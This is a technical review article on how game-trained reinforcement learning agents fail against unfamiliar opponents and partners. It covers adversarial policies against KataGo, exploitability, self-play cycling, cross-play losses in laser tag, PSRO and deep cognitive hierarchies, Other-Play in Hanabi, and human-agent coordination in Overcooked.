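# Brittleness of game-trained reinforcement learning agents to unfamiliar opponents and adversarial policies

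## What it means for a game-playing agent to be robust

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Games suit the method because their rules already supply the reward, and agents trained this way have beaten the best human players of Go and of several video games. However, they do not always play as well against unfamiliar opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, although this opponent loses to most amateurs. Agents with this weakness are usually called brittle, meaning that they play competently in the situations that training produced but can fail, sometimes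 absurdly, just outside them.

How much training on payoffs can improve on that is mostly an empirical question, but it also depends on what a robust agent is required to do. Game theory provides the terms for stating those requirements.

### Policies, payoffs and equilibria

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. In current programs it is usually a neural network that takes in the board, the screen or the cards and gives a probability for each available action. Training is meant to raise the policy's expected payoff, its average score over everything that chance and the other players may do. This payoff therefore depends on the other players' policies. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) points out that nobody can find or assess a good strategy independently of what the other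 players do.

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs don't have to cancel out, so the players may share some or all of their interests.

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent. Because a fixed opponent can be treated as part of the environment, finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) bases a testing method on this fact. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone.

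In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the value of the game on average, meaning the average payoff that player gets when both sides play optimally. This guarantee holds against any opponent, even one who knows the policy and has prepared for it. *Student of Games* (2021) calls this property perfect defence. Equilibrium policies in these games are also interchangeable. If a game has several equilibria and each player takes a policy from a different one, the two policies still form an equilibrium.

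Neither property carries over to general-sum games. Suppose two drivers each score 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria. But if a driver who keeps left meets one who keeps right, both score 0, even though each is playing an equilibrium policy.

### Exploitability

The guarantee suggests a measure of how far a policy falls short of it. For a policy x in a two-player zero-sum game with value v, where u(x, y) is the expected payoff of x against an opponent's policy y,

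exploitability(x) = v − min over y of u(x, y).

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a single player's strategy as the value of the game minus the worst payoff that any opponent can force on that player.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0. A player might choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

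- Against constant rock the player wins with paper and loses with scissors: 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 a round.
- Against constant scissors the player wins with rock and loses with paper: 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 a round.
- Against constant paper the player wins with scissors and loses with rock: 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 a round.

No mixture of the three constant opponents can hurt the player more than the worst of them, so constant paper is a best response and the exploitability is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. Most tests would miss this weakness because the player beats the other two constant opponents and breaks even against both a copy of itself and an opponent who picks each move a third of the time.

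In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each move with equal probability and has an exploitability of 0. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it only breaks even on average, while always playing paper would win every round. Equilibrium play protects against loss, but a player who wants to exploit a weak opponent has to depart from it and accept some risk.

### What researchers expected of self-play

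In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest form as a loop in which the agent trains until it beats the version it started from, then repeats the process against its improved self. This keeps the opponent at about the right strength, which matters because a learner that wins nearly every game gets almost no signal about how to improve.

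There were decent reasons to expect self-play to produce robust agents. A self-play opponent gains by exploiting mistakes, so the agent should encounter its own weaknesses and learn to correct them. Wang and colleagues grant that this works up to a point, since self-play tends to find the exploits that are easy to discover. A stronger reason came from the theory of fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far, and in two-player zero-sum games these averages are known to converge to a Nash equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver (2016) built a neural-network version on this result in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*.

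In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players open with rock and then play the best response to each other's average record, with ties going to the newer move. Their first six moves are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors. After one round the average record is pure rock, which has an exploitability of 1. The exploitability falls to 1/2 after two rounds, 1/3 after three, and 1/6 after six.

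Only the average converges, though. Each best response along the way always plays the same move, so it is as exploitable as a policy can be. The simple loop does no averaging and trains each new agent only against the latest one. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, rock replaces scissors, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Every new agent beats its predecessor in every round, so a chart of results against the previous version would show a perfect win rate even though exploitability stays at 1.

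The cause is non-transitivity, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play implicitly assumes that an agent which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Elo ratings, the standard way of ranking chess players and programs, rest on the same assumption. Elo gives each player a number f and models the probability that v beats w as 1/(1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))), with α a positive constant. No choice of numbers can make this probability exceed one half for A against B, B against C and C against A. A tester can also miss a cycle by seeing only some of the players, as when someone who has seen only rock and paper concludes that paper is the better player.

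How serious the problem is depends on the game and the algorithm. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, where both players see everything, but can oscillate in games with hidden cards or simultaneous moves. Some researchers argue that play in real games becomes more transitive as skill rises. Even with hidden information, cycling may be avoidable. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) made 7,000 training runs on five games small enough for exact measurement. Carefully tuned ordinary policy-gradient algorithms, run in self-play, were no more exploitable than methods designed around fictitious play and other equilibrium-finding procedures. They suggest that these ordinary algorithms already reduce cycling by limiting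 the size of each update and rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random. They limit their conclusions to what five rather similar games can support, and they tested only one algorithm from each competing family.

### Positions that training rarely reaches

Suppose the cycling never occurs. Another gap remains, and it is harder to close, because it follows from what training maximises.

The training distribution is the set of situations and opponents that an agent meets during training, with the frequency of each. Expected payoff is an average over that distribution, so a mistake in a rare situation barely lowers it. For example, if a Go position arises once in a million training games, and the agent's usual move there loses when the right move would win, the mistake lowers a 50% win rate to 49.9999%. The sampling error of a win rate over n games is about 0.5/√n, so a developer would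 have to play about 250 billion games before the error shrank to the size of the effect. Improving a common opening enough to win one more game in ten thousand would raise the training score a hundred times as much as fixing the mistake.

If the same agent plays an opponent who can steer every game into that position, its win rate falls from 49.9999% to zero.

The learning rule applies the same weighting. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network in the direction that raises expected payoff, and they weight each state's contribution to that direction by how often the current policy visits it. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, say the fundamental problem with the method is that its objective is insensitive to improvement at unlikely states, even where near-optimal play requires that improvement. In their two-state example, learning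 makes this worse. The agent starts out spending 20% of its time in one state, but as it learns to do well in the other, that share falls to as little as one part in ten million, and progress stalls for a long time. Something similar can happen in self-play because both sides share a policy, so once it has learned to avoid a line of play as bad, neither side visits the positions that follow.

Theorists measure the mismatch with a distribution mismatch coefficient, which *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) defines as the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the play of interest visits a state to that state's weight in a reference distribution. The reference is typically the distribution from which training starts. In the Go example, the corresponding ratio is a million.

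An agent may still play rare positions well, because neural networks generalise, and what they learn in common positions often works in uncommon ones. Without this, no program could play Go, since almost every game reaches unfamiliar positions within a few dozen moves. But training does very little to correct mistakes in rare positions, so whether the network plays them well depends on luck and its architecture. The convergence proofs do not help much either, because they concern idealised learners that eventually get every position right, and Go has roughly 10^172 possible states.

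*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured rare failures of this kind in simulated humanoids trained to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so a test of ten thousand attempts would probably have shown no falls. Showing by random trials that a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε trials. The team then trained a second network to predict failures, using data from earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent, and ran the agent from the starting poses that looked worst. This search found a fall after a median of 33 attempts, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. The starting poses all came from the ordinary distribution, so the agents were failing within their training conditions, and only a search aimed at failure revealed this in a reasonable number of attempts.

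An equilibrium policy would have no such weakness in any position an opponent could reach. It has to handle every position an opponent can steer it into, even through foolish moves, and can ignore only those that its own moves rule out. Training against strong opponents does not cover all of these positions. Lanctot and colleagues observe that an agent trained to respond to equilibrium strategies will not generalise to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. Weak or eccentric players take the game into those parts.

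### Four claims under one word

"Robust" can mean at least four things for a game-playing agent, and evidence that an agent is robust in one sense may do little to show that it is robust in another.

The weakest claim is that an agent is strong against typical opponents. Win rates, tournament results and Elo ratings measure this strength relative to whoever took part. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) notes that a best response is hard to evaluate in a large game, so developers often test against one fixed opponent that the agent did not meet in training. The paper reports exact exploitability for mid-sized games, but for no-limit Texas hold'em it reports a positive win rate against a single program, Slumbot. Such figures can make an agent look much stronger than it is. Timbers and colleagues used a standard algorithm with default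 settings to train an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards. The agent lost 0.72 a game to a program built by regret minimisation, a technique for approaching equilibrium. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.4 a game, slightly more than a best response would win against a player who acts at random.

Robustness can also mean playing well with or against agents that were trained independently. Cross-play tests this by pairing agents from separate training runs, and joint-policy correlation expresses the result as the reward lost when the partner changes. The new partner or opponent is not trained to exploit the agent, and may differ from the old one without being stronger. This kind of robustness is often the one that matters in cooperative and other general-sum games, because flawless play with training partners does not guarantee good play with others. However,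 the agents paired in cross-play usually come from the same algorithm, and humans may differ from them in ways that they do not differ from each other.

Robustness can also mean strength against an opponent optimised to win. Exploitability measures this directly, but computing it is not always feasible. Rudolph and colleagues compute it in under two minutes on ordinary hardware for games with millions of distinguishable situations, but this is infeasible for Go. The alternative is to hold the agent fixed and train an adversarial policy solely to beat it with legal moves. Whatever the adversary wins is a lower bound on exploitability. If the adversary fails, a better one might still succeed, so a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one.

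Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability is also too coarse a measure for games like chess. A superb player with one losing line and a player who always resigns are both maximally exploitable, though the first player's weakness is harder to find. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) measures this difficulty as training-compute robustness, the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the agent at a chosen rate, with the adversary allowed no more computation per move than the agent. A successful attack again establishes only an upper bound, since another attack that needs less computation may exist.

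The remaining claim is invariance to how the same payoffs are presented, which does not involve the opponent. Game theory treats rock-paper-scissors and a game with three coloured buttons and the same payoff table as one game. A neural network receives pixels or symbols, and nothing in its training ensures that it treats the two versions alike, so even zero exploitability in one implies nothing about the other. Invariance can be tested by changing the presentation while keeping the payoffs, then comparing the play. Rotating a Go board is the simplest case, and KataGo by default averages its network's move probabilities over the symmetries of the board, which builds in some of this invariance by hand. In a harsher test, Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues (2022) added two stones to a position, chosen so that KataGo's own deeper search gave almost the same estimate of who was winning. The program began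 to play poorly when it searched fewer than 50 positions a move. Wang and colleagues, who discuss this work, object that the altered record implies a move KataGo would not have chosen, and that anyone able to place the opponent's stones has easier ways to win. The objection is fair as a complaint about realism, but the result still counts as a test of invariance, because a context-invariant policy, one that depended only on the payoffs, would have played the altered position about as well as the original.

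## Laser tag: agents matched with players from another training run

Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag on small grids, then swapped players between pairs. The swapped agents had learned on the same map with the same algorithm, and none had been trained to exploit an unfamiliar opponent. The new pairs still had a lower combined score than the original pairs, by between a third and nearly three quarters depending on the map.

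Each player sees only part of the grid: 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. At every step, both players simultaneously choose to move, sidestep, turn, stand still or fire a beam of light straight ahead with unlimited range. A player hit twice is tagged and returns to a starting position. The player who made the tag scores 1 point, and the tagged player loses none. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, enough for dozens of tags.

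The game is general-sum because a tag adds a point without taking one away. Two players who often find and tag each other both score higher than two who seldom meet.

The agents are independent learners, so each has its own network and treats the other player as part of its surroundings. Unlike in self-play, each network can adapt to the habits of a separate one throughout training. The team used a learning algorithm called Reactor but noticed similar effects with an older one, DQN, so the choice of algorithm probably does not explain the loss.

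### The joint-policy correlation matrix

To measure the loss, the team repeated the whole training run several times and changed only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its chance events. Each run produces one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. The joint-policy correlation matrix has a row for each player 1 and a column for each player 2, and each cell holds the combined score of that pairing, averaged over 100 episodes. The diagonal cells belong to pairs that trained together, and the other cells to pairs that trained apart. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O the mean of the rest, the proportional loss is

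R = (D − O)/D.

On the smallest map, small2, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, so R = 10.41/30.44, or 34.2%. The loss was 62.5% on small3 and 71.7% on small4. Players can see almost everything on small2, and Lanctot and colleagues link the growing loss to the larger share of the map that is out of view on the other two. This is plausible, since a player who cannot see the other has to rely on what its training partner usually did. But the maps also differ in size and layout, and the experiment does not separate these possible causes.

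The team ran the same test on two other grid games and found almost no loss. The loss was 0.3% in Gathering, which has no tagging and gives players a point for each apple they collect, and 2.2% in Pathfind, where both players score once both have reached their destinations. The team's explanation is that these games presumably require no coordination, so each policy works independently of the other.

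The way D and O are calculated supports this explanation. Every policy has the same weight in both averages, so if each player's score depended only on its own policy, D and O would be equal apart from sampling error, even if some runs produced much better players than others. A large loss therefore means that scores depend on which policies are paired.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to train against a mixture of many policies. They call the method policy-space response oracles (PSRO), where an oracle is a procedure that returns a best response.

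1. Give each player a set containing a single policy, which acts at random.
2. Simulate games between every combination of policies in the sets and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which a move is the choice of a whole policy. Compute a mixture for each player, which assigns a probability to every policy in the set.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode, draw the opponent's policy from its mixture. The result approximates a best response to the mixture.
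5. Add the new policies to the sets, fill in the missing entries of the table, and go back to step 3.

Several older methods differ only in the mixture. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the simple loop that cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Weighting all earlier policies equally gives fictitious play, and using an equilibrium of the table gives the double oracle algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors, if double oracle starts with rock, it first adds paper. The equilibrium of the table for rock and paper is always to play paper, so the algorithm then adds scissors. The equilibrium of the full table is to play each move a third of the time. Nothing beats that, so the algorithm stops with an exploitability of 0.

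An equilibrium mixture may give some policies no weight at all, and the next policy would then get no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee each policy in a set of K + 1 a probability of at least γ/(K + 1), where γ is an exploration rate. With γ = 0.4 and ten policies, each one turns up in at least 4% of episodes. Their preferred way of computing the mixture borrows the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

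rate of change of x_k = x_k × (payoff of policy k − average payoff of the mixture),

where x_k is the share of policy k. Policies that do better than average gain share. If a share drops below the minimum, the method moves to the nearest mixture that respects it.

### Deep cognitive hierarchies

PSRO is slow because each round may train a network from scratch, and the network has to relearn basic skills before it can learn anything about its opponents. Deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH) approximate PSRO by running the rounds in parallel. The developer fixes the number of levels in advance and starts one learning process for each player at each level. The level 0 policy acts at random. Every other policy trains against a mixture of the opponent's policies at its own level and below, while those policies are still changing.

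The processes exchange policies through a central disk, so each one works with slightly outdated copies. They estimate the mixtures from sampled episodes instead of storing a payoff table, which would need K^n entries for n players with K policies each. This makes the method somewhat less accurate but lets it run at a scale that would be difficult for PSRO.

With ten levels, the losses in laser tag fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%.

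| Game and map | Independent learners: together | apart | loss | DCH: together | apart | loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

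In the paper's small3 row, the scores give losses of 60.7% and 13.1%, which do not match the losses listed, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper also lists a "reduction" of 28.7% for small2, but this is the percentage-point difference between losses of 34.2% and 5.5%. In relative terms, DCH removed about 84% of the loss on that map.

Pairs trained apart also improved in absolute terms, from 5.71 to 15.90 on small4. However, pairs trained together scored about 7% less than before on small2 and small4, and 17% less in Pathfind, where there was hardly any loss to repair.

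Most of the benefit on small4 came from the first few levels. The loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five. When Lanctot and colleagues tested the top-level policy without the mixture, the loss was 14.7% on small2, 27% on small3 and 11.8% on small4. They take this as evidence that the mixture matters during play as well as in training, but on small4 the single policy did better than the mixture.

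"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" describes its aim as general policies that work well in any context, but the matrix tests only part of that. Each DCH agent played DCH agents from other runs, and none played an independent learner or a person.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) compared four training methods by pairing their agents with unseen partners from four sources, in 96,000 episodes. Agents from two methods that train with a population of partners depended on the procedure that had generated their training partners. Agents trained with partners given human-like cognitive limits did not show the same dependence.

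### Low exploitability or high winnings in Leduc poker

In Leduc poker, the team could compute exploitability exactly and compare their methods, PSRO and DCH, with Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious play. Exploitability fell faster at first with PSRO and DCH but then levelled off, and neural fictitious play ended with lower exploitability. PSRO and DCH did better against fixed opponents, which were a random player and two programs built by regret minimisation, one of which always chose its most probable action.

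Lanctot and colleagues suggest two reasons. Neural fictitious play learns an average policy at every decision, including those late in a hand, whereas PSRO draws a complete policy at the start of the hand and keeps it, so its mixing is less precise where poker needs precision. However, PSRO's policies have trained specifically to exploit flawed opponents, and may recognise a flaw during the hand and adapt to it. The exploration rate involved a similar trade-off for DCH, where γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability and γ = 0.1 won the most from fixed opponents. A wider range of training opponents therefore helped against other players but did not produce the least exploitable policy.

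Part of the trouble comes from the parallel approximation. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, tested DCH on small random payoff tables and found that it rarely came close to equilibrium unless they carefully lowered the learning rate during training. When a low level changes its best response, every level above it has to readjust. Their version freezes the lowest level once it stops improving, then adds a new one at the top. This restores PSRO's guarantee of convergence in two-player zero-sum games, and the method approached equilibrium in Leduc.

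PSRO can still take too long to converge. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that for any version of PSRO that computes the mixture from the current table alone, any starting policy and any N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which the procedure either fails to reach an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first.

PSRO was also among the methods that failed to outperform ordinary policy gradients in the 7,000 runs by Rudolph and colleagues. They point out that each round of PSRO requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. They also consider Leduc a poor guide to large games, because success in Leduc depends on precise play in a few situations that recur constantly, while large games require strong play in a vast number of situations that never came up in training. This is a reason not to read much into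 the 2017 poker results, whichever method did better in them.

Much of the recent work tries to make the procedure more efficient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, identify the simulated games as the main bottleneck and replace the growing set of policies with a window of limited size. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) trains all players' best responses from shared experience. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model replaces reinforcement learning and writes each new policy as readable code. Reaching equilibrium faster would not be enough for laser tag, because two training runs in a general-sum game can arrive at different equilibria.

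### What the lost reward measures

In the laser tag result, the total number of tags fell when agents played with partners from another training run. The matrix cannot show whether agents were beaten by unfamiliar opponents, because each cell adds the two players' scores, and that total might not change even if one player started winning every exchange. The paper's appendix labels its videos of pairs trained together "coordination" and those of pairs trained apart "miscoordination", which fits a drop in the pair's combined tags rather than a defeat of one player by the other.

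In a zero-sum game, the two players' scores would always cancel, so every entry in the matrix would be zero. The appendix proposes a separate table for each player in such games. Because this laser tag game is not zero-sum, the experiment is not evidence that independent learners are exploitable, and it does not conflict with the convergence results for fictitious play in two-player zero-sum games. Two pairs could each be at an equilibrium and still fail after swapping partners, as could drivers from countries that drive on different sides of the road.

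The exact size of the loss is also uncertain. The table gives no margins of error, and its cells are not independent, because each policy plays in every cell of its row or column. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) criticise this common design in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* and use each run in only one pairing per estimate. In one of their experiments, three of eight runs produced noticeably weaker policies, which would have lowered the scores in a large share of the pairings in a full matrix. Weak runs alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 20.15 against 5.71, but they could have changed the exact percentages.

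### Cross-play in later experiments

A weak fixed opponent would have been a poor substitute for cross-play. *Syllabus* (2024) trained laser tag agents for 65.5 million steps with three forms of self-play, two of which also used earlier versions of the agent as opponents. The three methods showed no visible difference against a random player. Longer training might have produced one, but a random player also gives an agent few chances to go wrong.

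Lanctot and colleagues kept the map fixed, so the losses they measured come from the change of player alone. In *MAESTRO*, Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) varied both the map and the opponent in a zero-sum version of laser tag. They argue that training has to choose the two together, because open ground is hardest against an attacker and winding corridors may be hardest against a defensive player. In their illustrative example, choosing each separately for its average difficulty leads to a combination on which the agent falls 0.4 short of the best possible score, while on the hardest combination it falls 0.6 short. Agents trained on such difficult combinations were more robust than agents from several other methods when they met new opponents on maps designed by people.

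Agents may also fail with new partners because they have learned to leave the work to someone else. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and each player who works loses 0.4. One player working while the other rests is an equilibrium, in which the worker ends up with 0.6 and the rester with 1. If two such pairs swap players, two resters may be matched and receive nothing.

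The same pattern appeared in trained agents. In a simplified kitchen game where movement had a small cost, one agent learned to avoid moving while its partner did the work, and when two idle agents were paired, they failed. In Tag, where two chasers cooperate to catch a runner, performance dropped sharply when either the other chaser or the runner was new.

The researchers' remedy gives each agent an imaginary partner that tries to lower its reward, with a penalty for straying too far from how the real partner behaves. This makes it risky for the agent to leave the work to its partner. The method kept performance with unfamiliar partners almost at the training level in both games, although the training score in Tag was slightly lower.

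Some agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners without any such remedy. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play with five random seeds and found that drivers from different runs did about as well together as drivers from the same run. All the runs started from a policy that imitated human driving, and a penalty kept them close to it. The paper attributes the result to this shared starting point. The laser tag agents had nothing comparable to keep their policies similar across runs.

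Runs that differ only in their seed are also more alike than agents from two separate developers would be. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this makes the usual test, which pairs such runs, too easy. They built 22 implementations of Other-Play, a training method designed to stop agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, and tested them in a cooperative game called Yokai. They discarded eleven that played poorly even with their own training partners. Among the rest, the average score was 4.89 between runs of the same implementation and 4.85 between different implementations, which is not a meaningful difference. This suggests that the usual test was not too easy here, but the result covers only one game and one method, which already aims at compatibility.

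The strength of entropy regularization can make a large difference for ordinary independent learners. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a game in which two players each press one of three buttons. They score 2 if both press the first or both press the second, −2 if one presses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either presses the third. Separate training runs are equally likely to settle on the first or the second button, so pairs from different runs average 0, although the third button would have guaranteed them 1.

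This setting, the entropy coefficient, controls how strongly training rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. Forkel and colleagues prove that, above some finite value, an idealised form of policy-gradient learning reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, so exchanging partners does not lower the score. In the button game, this value is between 1.0 and 1.2. Real networks behaved similarly in the card game Hanabi, where a high coefficient made partners from separate runs score almost as well together as partners from the same run.

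More randomness might therefore have reduced the loss in laser tag too. Lanctot and colleagues list the entropy values they tried for poker but not for laser tag, where they report only that parameter values had little effect on DCH. In Yokai, however, an entropy coefficient high enough to make all runs agree produced extremely poor play, even after Forkel and colleagues removed the randomness by making each agent always take its most probable action.

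## Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy: players who learned different conventions

A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, like keeping left in the example of the two drivers, and it works only if the other players use it too. Training on payoffs gives an agent a reason to adopt one of these conventions, but no reason to prefer the one a stranger has adopted. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. More training of the same kind does not solve it, because the payoffs remain equal.

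### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 if they both pull the same one of nine identical levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

In self-play, the same algorithm controls both players, so they can settle on any of the nine identical levers and score 1. Another training run will probably settle on a different one. Agents from two separate runs match with probability 1/9, for an expected score of about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever, the only one that a stranger can single out. The odd lever would be the better choice for strangers even if it scored only 0.12, but agents trained by self-play never choose it because any other lever scores more with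 a training partner.

This reasoning assumes that the players share no other cues. People often share some, as in the economist Thomas Schelling's puzzle about where to look for a friend lost in New York, but an agent trained from scratch has no such background.

The remedy from laser tag, training against a hierarchy of policies, would not help here. A level 0 policy pulls a random lever, so its partner scores 0.1 on average by choosing one of the nine identical levers and 0.09 by choosing the odd one. Level 1 therefore picks one of the nine, and every higher level does best by copying it. A second run may pick a different one at level 1. Before finding their own method, Hu and colleagues had tried cognitive hierarchies, a related method called k-level reasoning, and training in populations. Agents from separate runs of these methods did not coordinate well in the card game Hanabi, which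 the team calls unsurprising given the lever game. However, *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) later reported competitive results from k-level reasoning when all the levels were trained at the same time.

### Other-Play and the colours of Hanabi

The method that Hu and colleagues propose, Other-Play, makes arbitrary choices unprofitable during training. The developer supplies the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling its states and actions that leave the game unchanged. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when π₁ plays with π₂. Other-Play instead maximises

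average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine identical levers. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever now has a partner that pulls a random one of the nine, so it scores 1/9 in training. The odd lever stays where it is and pays 0.9. Agents trained this way chose it, and they scored 0.9 with strangers as well as with their training partners.

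Hanabi is a much harder test. Players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or rank. The game ends early if the players make three wrong plays.

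Hints are scarce, so players benefit from giving them extra meaning. One self-play agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another training run treated the same hint as an instruction to play the second card, and the rules favour neither reading.

*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes that Hanabi's five colours can be renamed in 5! = 120 ways without changing the game. Other-Play gives each agent its own random renaming in every training game. If one agent uses a red hint to mean "play your newest card", its partner may see the hint as blue, so the code fails, but a hint that identifies useful cards still works.

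Hu and colleagues added this to an existing self-play algorithm, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They also tested an auxiliary task that trains the network to predict whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each combination, they trained 12 agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs, and every pairing played 10,000 games.

| Training method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
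|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score about equally well when agents play with their training partners. With unfamiliar partners, Other-Play raised the score from 2.52 to 15.32. The auxiliary task, which does not address symmetries, raised it slightly more, so arbitrary colour codes were only part of the problem. Other-Play also leaves some private codes intact. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are renamed.

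The team then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. The team used each deck twice, once with each agent and with different people. The people averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The game with the Other-Play agent had the higher score on 15 decks, the same score on two and the lower score on three.

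Both agents' averages are higher than they would be under the usual rule, which gives a game 0 points if it ends on a third wrong play. The averages instead include the points players had collected before that play. Games ended this way 45% of the time with the Other-Play agent and 85% of the time with the other agent.

The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from runs that differed only in their seed, but it scored 9.15 with people, so cross-play can greatly overstate how well an agent plays with strangers. People's mistakes may account for some of the drop, but there were no scores from two people playing together for comparison.

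Other-Play also requires the developer to know the game's symmetries, which Cui and colleagues note are computationally hard to find. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead uses learned transformations, including some that go beyond relabelling.

### Overcooked with people

In Hanabi the players have to communicate because each knows something the other does not. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and both can see everything in it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points.

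Carroll and colleagues argue that a partner's mistakes in a cooperative game do more harm than an opponent's mistakes in a competitive one. In their competitive example, an agent chooses a branch that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In their cooperative example, the agent chooses a branch worth 8 if its partner plays well, but both get 1 when the partner blunders.

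For each of five Overcooked kitchens, researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They split the recordings into two sets and trained a model on each to imitate the players. One model served as a training partner for agents, and the other stood in for a human in tests. Agents trained by self-play or in a population of three scored very well when paired with themselves. Their scores fell sharply when they played with the test model, and they struggled to match the scores that the training partner achieved with it. An agent trained with the training partner did much better.

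The same pattern appeared more weakly with 60 real people, each paired with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model outscored the other two types in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). These figures exclude 41 games in which people did not play properly, for example by getting in the agent's way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

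The failures looked like clashes between conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would go one way round for a given task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the upper of two pots and waited there while their partner filled the lower one.

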